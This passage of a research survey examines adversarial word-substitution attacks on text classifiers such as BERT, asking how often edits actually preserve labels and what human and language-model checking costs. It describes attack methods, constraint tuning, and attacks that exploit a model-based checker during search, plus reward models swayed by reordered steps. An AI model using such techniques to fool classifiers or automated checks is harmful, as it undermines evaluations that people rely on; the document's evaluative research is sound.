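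*TaeBench* (2024), a collection of toxic adversarial comments, shows that filters can reject many examples that have kept their label. It started with 936,742 raw examples, and its automatic quality filters kept only 28%. Yet people who checked random samples judged 88.5% of the unfiltered examples to be still toxic, compared with 94.2% of the filtered ones. Those figures imply that about 86% of the discarded examples had also kept their label. The TCAB audit found that toxicity is an easy label to preserve, so the gap between the share rejected and the share that is invalid would probably be smaller for film reviews.

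Some attacks do change the meaning of the text about nine times in ten. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes another entry in the competition on fooling misinformation detectors, where human judges found that only 11% of the examples preserved the meaning. When the team examined a subset of its examples, about half had introduced false information, such as turning "a professional athlete" into "a professional maid". About a quarter had negated the original, for example by saying that a film without a soundtrack had one. In fact-checking, changes like these usually change the label too. The 11% figure applies to only one set of attacks on one kind of task.

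A more recent benchmark, *DecisionRobust* (2026), avoids the confusion by reporting raw and "label-consistent" success rates separately for attacks on the decision model Jev. It measures both before the researchers select examples that transfer to other models and before a final review of meaning. On one group of texts, TextFooler had a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but a substantially lower label-consistent rate.

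## Do attacks still work when the label must stay the same?

Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints that TextFooler applies during its search, rather than removing invalid examples afterward as a corrected count does. The program therefore kept searching until it found an acceptable edit or ran out of candidates. Its success rate fell from at least 85% to less than 15% on all five datasets they tried.

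### A stricter TextFooler

The new thresholds came from human judgements. In one survey, people saw pairs of words and judged whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on their answers, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples per threshold on whether the edit preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At 0.98, the average answer was about 4, or "agree". The 0.98 threshold isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's sentence threshold, because the new attack uses a different sentence encoder. The researchers also used a grammar checker, LanguageTool, to reject any edit that introduced an error.

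The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, still finds real mistakes, but far fewer. When it changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The table gives TFAdjusted's success rate against BERT with all three of its checks and with one removed.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No sentence check | No word check | No grammar check |
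|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| SNLI entailment pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| MNLI entailment pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

(For MNLI, the comparison with checks removed started from a slightly different figure, 14.3%.)

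The word check does the most to stop the attack, and the grammar check does almost nothing. Without the word check, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than ordinary TextFooler, so a sentence threshold of 0.98 blocked almost nothing there by itself. The sentence check is weaker on long texts like IMDB reviews, and it blocked more on the short Rotten Tomatoes sentences. These figures don't measure whether the blocked edits were bad.

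The edits that got through preserved meaning better, with the average rating rising from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp. People correctly told altered Rotten Tomatoes sentences from real ones 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for ordinary TextFooler and 50% for guessing. With an average near 4, many individual edits could still score lower, so the share of originals with a clearly meaning-preserving success may be lower than the table suggests.

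Nobody rated the edits to the entailment datasets. Swapping closely related words, such as "girl" for "kid", can still change an entailment label, so some of the 14.8% on MNLI may be label-changing examples.

### Better search or looser rules?

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than its predecessor, the genetic attack, had achieved, but TextFooler also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes sentences to test whether the search method or the looser constraints explained the higher rate.

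| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1%, with 77 queries | 95.0%, with 3,226 queries |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6%, with 27 queries | 12.0%, with 4,432 queries |

The genetic search did at least as well as TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, though its 1.4-point lead under the strict set could be chance. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. Its search does take much less computation, but success rates don't measure that advantage. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. A published gain of ten or twenty points over an earlier attack therefore means little unless both attacks used the same constraints.

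### Could people do better?

A program may find few valid edits because few exist or because it searches badly. Mozes and colleagues paid workers, who understood what the words meant, to attack IMDB reviews by hand. The workers fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews but often changed the sentiment in the process, and their success rate after correcting for this was only about 28%.

In practice rounds, the workers fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write an adversarial review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they could replace any words in an existing review without having to preserve its meaning or grammar. The rate fell to 49% once they had to preserve both. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did even worse than the paid workers.

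The table compares the workers with the four automatic attacks on the same reviews. The corrected rates count only successes that kept the review's sentiment.

| Attacker | Corrected success rate (label) | Average queries per label-preserving success | Edits that added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
| PSO | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |
| BAE | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
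| Faster genetic attack | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| People | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |

Across the study, Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, so the corrected rates may be a few points too high. The last column covers both failed and successful attempts.

The workers came last, but they also tried far fewer edits than the programs. They took an average of 111 minutes to attack four reviews, and testing 500 versions of a review by hand is impractical. Their edited reviews didn't sound more natural than the programs' either. Among the successes that kept their sentiment, readers rated the workers' reviews 0.50 points less natural than the originals on a five-point scale, compared with drops of 0.67 for TextFooler and 0.17 for PSO. The difference between the workers and each program could be due to chance. The workers' low score is therefore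 weak evidence that valid edits are rare, especially since TextFooler found label-preserving edits for nine in ten of the same reviews.

TextFooler's 92% is far higher than the 13.9% that TFAdjusted reached on IMDB. The attacks targeted different models, but the main reason for the gap is probably that TFAdjusted requires near-synonyms, which is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier switched to "positive". The change nearly reverses the phrase's meaning, so an attack that requires near-synonyms should reject it. Yet readers of the whole altered review rated its sentiment 1.0 out of 5 on average, the most negative score possible, so the label had stayed the same and the classifier was wrong.

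TextFooler still works on long reviews if its edits only have to preserve the label, but it mostly fails if they must also preserve the meaning and grammar.

### The case that BERT is robust

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues went further, arguing that the attacks succeed mainly because they feed the model poor text. Their evidence comes from human judgements of single replacements and from experiments on BERT, which used news items from the AG News dataset and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

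One experiment kept TextFooler from drifting away from the original text by comparing each new version with it instead of with the previous version. The experiment then raised the thresholds in steps.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
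| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Stopping the drift without changing either threshold lowered TextFooler's attack success by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. This is good evidence that much of its published success depended on edits its own rules were meant to exclude.

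The other three attacks had no minimum word similarity, so Hauser and colleagues gave them TextFooler's value of 0.5. On Yelp, the success rate of PWWS fell from 92% to 33%, BERT-Attack's from 93% to 50%, and BAE's from 32% to 0.4%. The BAE result is little evidence of BERT's robustness. The researchers explain that few of the words a masked language model suggests are close neighbours in the word vectors and also pass BAE's strict sentence check, so the attack had almost no candidates left to try. TextFooler doesn't have this problem because it takes its candidates from those same vectors.

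Some attacks replace common words with much rarer ones. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler replaced had occurred 4,240 times in the classifier's training data, and the median replacement only 19 times. PWWS and BAE showed the same pattern, though BERT-Attack used fairly common words. The rarity of the replacements helps to explain why the classifier fails, but the failure is still a weakness, because people use rare words too and one unusual word shouldn't make a classifier misread a clear complaint.

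Finally, the researchers tested a defence. They added altered copies of each text to the training data, with up to 40% of the words replaced by random neighbours. They chose which words to replace from those that most affected the prediction. This reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. At test time, the system also made eight randomly altered copies of each text and combined the classifier's outputs on them. With both steps, TextFooler's success rate fell to about 4% on each dataset, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point.

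The 4% is probably too optimistic, because TextFooler searched for examples against the classifier without the eight copies. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well an attack on the complete system would work. Even a perfect defence would show only that the weakness can be repaired, not that an ordinary BERT classifier never had it.

### Strict rules also discard valid edits

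A success rate under strict constraints, like a corrected count, is only a lower bound on how often valid edits can fool a model. Hauser and colleagues themselves raise this objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, which would reject all lower-scoring replacements, including some that people in their study had accepted.

TFAdjusted may miss many valid edits, though the number is uncertain. On Rotten Tomatoes, it succeeded 10.6% of the time. With the sentence encoder that Herel and colleagues substituted, TextFooler reached 61.4% on the same kind of text, counting only pairs that people found similar in meaning. Their standard was easier to meet and their victim was RoBERTa instead of BERT, so missed valid edits don't explain the whole 51-point gap. Still, an attack clearly keeps more good edits with a better similarity check than with a high threshold on a poor one.

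The published success rates of 80% and 90% greatly exaggerate how often meaning-preserving edits fool BERT, but the rates of 5% to 15% probably understate it. Hauser and colleagues would prefer a 10–20% success rate with valid examples and a good analysis to a higher rate with nonsensical examples.

### Typos and distractions

The argument that models are robust applies only to synonym attacks. Misspelling attacks are harder to dismiss, because readers can usually recover the original word. Readers' judgements of the Adversarial GLUE examples suggest a corrected success rate of very roughly 69% for the misspelling attack TextBugger on film-review sentences, far higher than any rate TFAdjusted achieved.

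Adding a distraction, such as a web address, also keeps the label the same. Wang and colleagues found that models did worse on text with distractions than on text with misspellings. Averaged over the tasks, DeBERTa, the best model they tested in 2021, scored 75% on misspellings and 47% on distractions, while BERT scored 32% and 24%.

The results show that distractions, such as a stray web address, can cause errors without changing the label, but not how often a randomly chosen distraction would do so. BERT scored 24% on the distraction items, while guessing would score about 46% on the tasks that include them. A score this far below chance suggests that the benchmark's creators picked items on which similar models were already known to fail. The paper is unclear about how they chose these items, but its sample distraction item did fool all three surrogate models.

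### What a low benchmark score means

The same problem affects the comparison between GLUE and Adversarial GLUE, which is the one critics of BERT's robustness cite most. In 2021, every model that Wang and colleagues tested scored at least 31 points lower on Adversarial GLUE than on the original GLUE tasks.

| Model (largest version tested) | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 33.7% |
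| ELECTRA | 93.2% | 41.7% |
| RoBERTa | 91.4% | 50.2% |
| T5 | 90.4% | 56.8% |
| ALBERT | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| DeBERTa | 92.7% | 60.9% |

The transfer filter guarantees that the three surrogate models would score zero on the automatic edits. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table closely resemble those surrogates but were trained from different random starting points, so their low scores partly result from how the researchers built the test.

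The benchmark also leaves out every original for which the attacks failed to produce a suitable example, so the drop from 93% to 61% is not an attack success rate. On SST-2, TextFooler produced a benchmark-quality example for about 9% of the sentences that the surrogates had classified correctly. DeBERTa got about 35% of TextFooler's items wrong across the five tasks. If it did the same on SST-2, it would be fooled on about 3% of the original sentences. A direct attack on DeBERTa would probably succeed more often, since it could search for that model's own weaknesses.

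Readers had confirmed the labels of the automatic edits, so apart from occasional mistakes in that check, the scores reflect real errors on label-preserving text, which the raw counts could not establish. Models with different designs share these errors, including ELECTRA and DeBERTa, which were not surrogates. Training methods meant to improve robustness barely helped. The best raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2% to 53.7%.

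### How newer models score

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on 576 Adversarial GLUE items in April 2025. The table gives their results for four large models, with DeBERTa's accuracy from 2021 for comparison. The averages weight the five tasks equally.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.5% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 74.4% | 76.8% |
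| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.6% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 87.7% | 77.7% | 75.6% |
| Grok 3 | 79.7% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 90.1% | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66.2% | 71.8% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 50.4% | 71.1% |
| DeBERTa (2021) | 57.9% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 79.0% | 58.4% | 62.7% |

(DeBERTa's average is higher here than in the previous table because this one uses only accuracy, and only one of MNLI's two test sets.)

The newer models had no special training for these tasks, yet they beat DeBERTa by 8 to 14 points on average. The comparison is only approximate because DeBERTa's scores come from the full test set of 4,978 items. The 576 items probably belong to the small portion that was public from the start, so some models may have seen them in training.

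Their remaining errors are hard to interpret because Deniz and colleagues give no scores for the same items before editing. For sentiment, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) provides a rough substitute. It reports that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of ChatGPT-4o, classifies about 93% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly. ChatGPT-4o scored 66% on the adversarial version, 27 points lower. Some of that gap is due to ambiguous sentences, since a single human reader matched the majority label on only 87% of the adversarial sentences that passed the human filter. The model would still be about 20 points below a typical reader.

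MNLI is a poorer test of robustness. About a fifth of its items in the full test set come from people or handwritten templates, and many of these require difficult reasoning, such as comparing quantities. These items are not edits of easier originals, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. DeBERTa scored only 23% on the items that people had written to defeat earlier models.

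Some low scores may reflect the format of a model's answers rather than misreading. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on another model's reasoning scored 0% on both SST-2 and RTE, where guessing would give about 50%. Its answers were most likely in a form the scoring program could not use.

All four large models are old by late 2026, and this test didn't search for attacks aimed at their weaknesses. Where researchers have attacked newer models directly, as with Jev, the classic edits have little effect. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older attack using typos, synonyms and paraphrases fooled GPT-4o about 1% of the time or less, while a newer adaptive attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, with a language model instead of people judging whether the meaning had survived.

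## What does human checking cost, and what is lost without it?

TCAB has about 1.5 million attacked texts, roughly 300 times as many as the 4,978 test items in Adversarial GLUE. Much of the difference is due to human checking. People read 3,218 of Adversarial GLUE's items before its creators accepted them, and the rest came from sources the creators trusted. In TCAB, people read 5,581 texts, or about one in 270, and the rest were included unread.

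### Why TCAB could leave its labels unchecked

Asthana and colleagues built TCAB for what they call attack identification, in which a program decides whether an attack has altered a text and, if so, which attack. They expect many attackers to use convenient public tools instead of writing their own, so recognising the tool could help a website trace a campaign of abuse or misinformation.

They trained three victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on each of six datasets. They then ran twelve attacks on texts the models had classified correctly, kept every edit that changed a prediction, and added 909,987 unaltered texts for comparison. Generating and assembling the attacks took a year.

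When the task is to identify which attack produced a text, the correct label doesn't depend on what the text means. Changing "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" made the recorded sentiment wrong, but the attack label is still correct because the researchers know which program they ran.

The task also needs a lot of data. Twelve attacks, three victims and six datasets make 216 combinations, averaging about 7,000 texts each. A collection the size of Adversarial GLUE would have 23 texts per combination, too few to learn what distinguishes one attack from another. The best simple systems that Asthana and colleagues trained on TCAB detected altered texts with about 92% accuracy and named the attack with about 67% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing.

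Label changes do some harm even here, because a detector trained to flag ordinary sentences like that one will raise false alarms about texts that have not fooled the classifier.

Unchecked labels would distort a robustness test much more, since the test compares a model's answers with the recorded labels. TCAB's documentation includes a standard question about whether there are tasks for which people should not use the dataset. Asthana and colleagues answer "No", which is too generous. They warn in the same document that some attacks change the true label, so anyone who scored a sentiment classifier on the unchecked texts would mark many correct answers wrong.

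### The price of one checked item

For Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues first paid applicants to label a training batch of 20 unaltered examples. They paid $0.40 per batch for the sentiment task (SST-2), $0.50 for duplicate questions (QQP) and $1.00 for each of the three entailment tasks. Those who qualified then labelled edited texts in batches of 10 for "twice as much" as in training, though it is unclear whether that means per batch or per example. Five people labelled each text.

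"Twice" could apply to the batch or to the single item. For sentiment, the two readings work out as follows.

- Twice per batch: a batch of 10 pays $0.80, so one judgement costs $0.08 and five cost $0.40.
- Twice per item: training paid $0.02 per item, so one judgement costs $0.04 and five cost $0.20.

The pay table gives rates per batch, which slightly favours the more expensive interpretation. Under either interpretation, readers also had to be paid for checking the texts they rejected, so the cost per accepted text is the cost of checking one text divided by the share of texts accepted.

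| Task | Cost per item checked | Share accepted | Cost per item accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | $0.20 or $0.40 | 47% | $0.43 or $0.86 |
| QQP | $0.25 or $0.50 | 32% | $0.77 or $1.54 |
| RTE | $0.50 or $1.00 | 42% | $1.18 or $2.37 |
| QNLI | $0.50 or $1.00 | 30% | $1.66 or $3.32 |
| MNLI | $0.50 or $1.00 | 29% | $1.71 or $3.41 |

An accepted MNLI item costs about four times as much as an accepted sentiment item, because readers are paid two and a half times as much per judgement and reject more of the items they read.

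The acceptance rates come from attacks that change single words. If readers accepted rewritten sentences equally often, checking all 3,218 items cost between $3,800 and $7,600. Training batches for 100 applicants per task added about $390. These are small sums for a research project, so readers' pay alone doesn't explain why the benchmark is so small. Wang and colleagues also started from few originals. They sampled 1,000 from each of the larger datasets, and the sets they used had only 872 originals for sentiment and 277 for RTE.

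### Checking all of TCAB

Having five people read each of TCAB's 1.5 million attacks would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the price for sentiment texts. The full price range of $0.20 to $1.00 per item gives roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million, but the upper part of that range is based on entailment pairs, and TCAB contains only sentiment and toxicity texts.

The estimate is higher at TCAB's pay rates. Asthana and colleagues paid $0.10 per judgement, or $0.20 for IMDB reviews, which are long, and also used five readers per text. About 152,000 of the attacks are on IMDB reviews, so checking the full collection at these rates would cost about $830,000. Their audit cost about $3,200.

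The rates were set so that workers would earn at least $15 an hour, which allows 24 seconds for a short text. At that speed, the full check would take about 55,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work for one person. IMDB reviews average 231 words and were allotted 48 seconds each, so a worker would have to read about 290 words a minute, with no time left to choose a rating. Workers could take longer and earn less, but hurried reading may be one more reason the audit found so few IMDB labels intact.

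These estimates exclude the marketplace's commission, the cost of finding and training readers, and the time researchers spend writing instructions and catching careless work. Recruitment would be a serious problem at this scale. Seventy people qualified for the sentiment task in Adversarial GLUE, and if they shared 7.5 million judgements, each would have to make about 107,000.

Asthana and colleagues write that a version of TCAB with only human-verified attacks would be useful but "much more expensive to create". Their audit already contains a small version: about 3,770 of its 5,581 texts kept their label, at a cost of about $0.85 each. That is more texts than passed Adversarial GLUE's human filter. Although the audit's standard was looser than Adversarial GLUE's four votes out of five, these texts would be more useful for a robustness test than the other 1.5 million in TCAB.

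### What a sample can and cannot tell

Reading a random sample is the usual compromise between checking everything and checking nothing. It estimates what share of the whole collection is valid. If a share p of the sample passes, the 95% margin of error for a sample of n texts is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table gives the margin when about half the texts in a collection are valid and when about 95% are. The cost assumes TCAB's rate of $0.50 per text.

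| Texts checked | Margin if about 50% are valid | Margin if about 95% are valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±4.3 points | $50 |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±1.9 points | $250 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points | $2,500 |

The margin-of-error formula doesn't include the size of the collection, so a random sample of 500 is about as informative for 1.5 million texts as for 50,000. People therefore need to check only a tiny share of a large dataset. But halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The formula also covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the readers' judgements.

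Results for subgroups are much less certain than the overall figure. TCAB's audit took at most 30 texts from any one combination, and a sample of 30 has a margin of error of up to 18 points. That is precise enough to identify a disastrous combination but not to rank similar ones.

An audit also can't identify the bad texts that nobody read. Deleting the roughly 1,800 texts that failed TCAB's audit would remove about 0.1% of the collection and barely change its overall quality. A researcher could instead drop whole groups that did badly, such as BAE's attacks on SST-2, where only 31% of texts kept their labels, but this would discard the valid texts in that group and keep all the label-changing texts in the remaining groups.

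### An audit of altered reasoning

The limits of sampling also matter in current work. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning and which developers use to train other models. The researchers altered solutions to maths problems in three ways that should not affect whether the solution is correct: adding steps that only restate earlier ones, changing the order of steps, or inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". If the score changes, the reward model is reacting to something other than correctness.

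This argument depends on the alterations being harmless, and reordering steps is risky. If one step computes a = 6 and the next independently computes b = 4, swapping them is harmless, but moving the step that adds a and b ahead of either one breaks the reasoning. A program tracked which steps depended on which, but it made mistakes.

Three graduate researchers checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which alteration each was meant to contain. They rejected as invalid 3.6% of the solutions with added steps, 11.3% of those with reordered steps, and 1.1% of those with confident phrases.

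Shihab and colleagues started with 5,000 solutions and kept 4,687. They say they removed unreadable outputs and alterations that human checks had found invalid. But the audit can account for only a small part of the 313 removals. Even if all 500 audited solutions had been reorderings, an 11.3% invalid rate would account for only 57. The paper describes no human check of the other 4,500.

Invalid reorderings therefore probably remain in the test. The paper reports results for each alteration on the full retained set, so every solution seems to have undergone all three. At a rate of 11.3%, about 565 of 5,000 reorderings would be invalid. Even if all 313 removals were invalid reorderings, which is unlikely, about 250 would remain. This estimate is rough, because if the audit was split evenly among the three alterations, it covered only about 170 reorderings, and the number left could be anywhere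 from almost none to about 500.

The main finding on reordering still holds. Changing the order of steps raised the reward model Math-Shepherd's score by more than 10% for 32.8% of solutions. Invalid reorderings could explain at most about a third of those cases, and there is no obvious reason why broken reasoning should score higher. Reordering also weakened the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and the correctness of the final answer, from 0.38 to about 0.23, but this result is less secure. Part of the drop could come from the model correctly scoring solutions lower when their steps no longer followed, even though the final answer was still correct.

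Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that checking only 500 solutions is a limitation. The audit is reassuring enough for the confident phrases, where about one alteration in a hundred was invalid. But it also found a problem with the reorderings that only a full check could have fixed.

### When people write the examples

Researchers can have people write the adversarial examples rather than check a program's output. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for entailment in *Adversarial NLI*. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to match. The writer saw the model's prediction at once and could keep trying until the model got it wrong, with up to 5 tries in the first round and 10 in later rounds.

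Two other people then labelled each example that had fooled the model. If only one of them agreed with the writer, a third person decided. The test set contains only examples where two checkers confirmed the writer's label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process.

Using two readers and a tie-breaker costs less per example than using five readers, as Adversarial GLUE does, but it is less strict. Suppose each reader is right 90% of the time, independently, in a two-class task. Two readers with a tie-breaker need 2.2 judgements per example on average, and they accept 97% of correctly labelled examples and about 3% of wrongly labelled ones. A rule requiring four votes out of five accepts 92% of correctly labelled examples and about 0.05% of wrongly labelled ones. In practice the gap would be smaller, since readers' mistakes are not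 independent.

The checks removed a large share of the writers' apparent successes. The table shows the model's error rate on Wikipedia passages before and after checking.

| Round | Model | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 14.8% | 6.9% | 47% |

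People who write adversarial examples also overcount their successes, even when they understand the text and know that others will check it. The share of successes that checkers confirmed fell as the models improved, as expected for automatic attacks. The larger number of attempts in later rounds may have contributed, since writers may settle for a doubtful example after repeated failures.

Nie and colleagues report time but no dollar figures. A confirmed example took its writer 283 seconds on average, which would cost $1.18 at $15 an hour. About two examples went to the checkers for each one confirmed, and each needed two or three judgements. Checking therefore adds between $0.39 and $1.17 at Adversarial GLUE's entailment rates. The total, roughly $1.60 to $2.35, is no higher than the $1.71 to $3.41 for an accepted machine-made MNLI item. This total leaves out bonuses and the time spent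 on passages where the writer never fooled the model, so the true cost was higher. Still, a program that writes entailment examples for free saves much less than it seems to once people have to confirm the labels.

Human attacks are expensive for sentiment classification. The workers whom Mozes and colleagues paid to attack film reviews word by word needed about 28 minutes per review, and they fooled the model without changing the true label on 28% of the reviews. At $15 an hour, each valid example would cost about $25, compared with less than $1 for a checked automatic one. Finding a few words in a long review that will mislead a model takes a person longer than writing a fresh sentence.

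You and Lowd proposed dividing this work between a person and a program. In their system, an attack finds the influential words and suggests replacements, and a person chooses one or types something better. In one review, the attack PWWS had changed "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer". Using the attack's hint about where to edit, a person wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also fooled the classifier. The person choosing the word can immediately reject one that reverses the review's meaning, so fewer bad examples reach the paid checkers. The evidence is preliminary because You and Lowd made all 532 pilot examples and rated their quality themselves.

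The Dynabench platform, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, also has people write examples against models. One objection, from You and Lowd, is that such examples take a long time to make and depend on the writers' imagination. A second reader is still needed, because half of the apparent successes in Adversarial NLI's later rounds failed the check.

### Labels that experts dispute

Some doubtful labels got through anyway. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist with ten years' experience in the field reviewed all 3,200 pairs in Adversarial NLI's development set, which researchers use for tuning and analysis. The linguist disagreed with the recorded label on 3.3% of pairs from the first round, 2.5% from the second and 2.2% from the third, a total of about 84 pairs. The work took several hundred hours, at least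 five minutes per pair, though much of that time was spent sorting the pairs by 40 types of reasoning.

In one disputed pair, the premise explains how to limbo and mentions that people traditionally played it with a broom. The hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance, and the recorded label is "neutral". Williams and colleagues counted this as an error. They kept a separate category for pairs where more than one label seemed reasonable, so the 84 pairs do not include every doubtful case.

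Two checkers can also agree on a label that others would reject. In another pair, the premise is that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers chose "contradiction", because in conversation "some" usually implies "not all". But in logic, anyone who gives all also gives some, so the model's prediction of "entailment" is defensible.

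A correct label can even become wrong over time without anyone editing the text. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis, written in 2019, is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This was true at the time, and the recorded label is "entailment". In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date should answer "contradiction", but the test will mark that answer wrong.

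### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose that a share ε of a test's recorded labels are wrong. A perfect model gives the true label every time, so the test marks it wrong on every mislabelled item, and its score is 1 − ε. In a two-class task, a model with true accuracy a can also gain points by accident, when its mistake happens to match a wrong label. If its mistakes are equally common on both sorts of item, its measured score is

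a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

The table shows what this does to three models.

| Wrong labels in the test | Perfect model | 90% accurate model | 80% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 3% | 97% | 87.6% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wrong labels lower models' scores and shrink the differences between them. In a two-class task with 30% of the labels wrong, a real difference of ten points shrinks to four, which may be too small to detect with a few hundred test items. With half the labels wrong, a perfect model would score about 50%, the same as random guessing.

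If every text that failed TCAB's audit had really changed class, a perfect classifier judged by the original labels would score only 67.6% on the audited texts, and 50.7% on the SST-2 texts among them. The true maximum scores are higher if, as seems likely, the audit undercounted the texts that kept their original class.

Adversarial NLI's label error rate is lower, at about 2.6%, and was harmless for the models of 2019, but wrong labels account for a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. If a model truly errs on 10% of items, about a fifth of its recorded errors come from wrong labels. If it errs on only 1%, the share is nearly three quarters. Learning anything from scores near the top therefore requires more careful label checking.

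The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to err on mislabelled and correctly labelled items, which fails badly on unchecked attacks. If 30% of the edited reviews in a test have changed sentiment but still carry their old labels, a model that classifies every review correctly scores only 70%. One that always repeats the original label scores 100%, although it is wrong about 30% of the reviews.

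## Can language models do the checking?

Paying five people to read every text in TCAB would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Language models can judge which attacks were valid for much less, and several research groups now use them for this. They catch most outright reversals but make enough mistakes to distort a success rate, and an attack that uses such a checker during its search tends to find texts that the checker misjudges.

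### A small model trained on GPT-4's scores

Zhou and colleagues built a checker to replace the human judges of their pilot study. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS against BERT on 15,300 texts from five datasets. GPT-4 compared each successful edit with its original, wrote a short analysis, and scored how close the two were in meaning from 1 to 5. This gave about 13,000 scored pairs. They used most of these to train TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write the same kind of analysis and score. About 79% of the pairs came from two sets of short film-review texts, and only 198 were full IMDB reviews.

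| Scores compared | Identical | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% |
| Trained checker and people | 86% | 99% |
| Trained checker and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% |

Zhou and colleagues support the checker mainly with the 99% figure, which counts scores within one point of each other as agreement, but one point is a large difference on a five-point scale. Two readers who scored at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. A checker that gave every pair a 2 would be within one point of every human score of 1, 2 or 3. If the pass mark is 3, a score of 2 and a score of 3 also count as agreement, although the example fails with a 2 and passes with a 3. The pass mark matters because raising it from 2 to 3 cut the corrected success rate by about two thirds in the earlier figures for TextFooler on film reviews.

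Oddly, a model trained only on GPT-4's scores agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does. Zhou and colleagues credit the training. They do not report how many pairs the human judges scored for this comparison, so chance could also explain the difference.

### A checker inside the search

The checker can run after an attack finishes, discarding any successful examples that score below the pass mark. It can also run during the search, scoring each candidate edit before it is tested on the victim model, so that the attack skips bad candidates and tries others. The table gives success rates against BERT with a pass mark of 3, as judged by the checker itself.

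| Dataset | TextFooler, filtered afterwards | TextFooler, checked during search | BAE, filtered afterwards | BAE, checked during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 5.9% | 43.2% | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| IMDB | 19.2% | 52.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 16.0% | 58.0% | 4.9% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 17.2% | 68.8% | 2.2% | 82.8% |
| Yelp | 16.8% | 71.0% | 0.5% | 68.0% |

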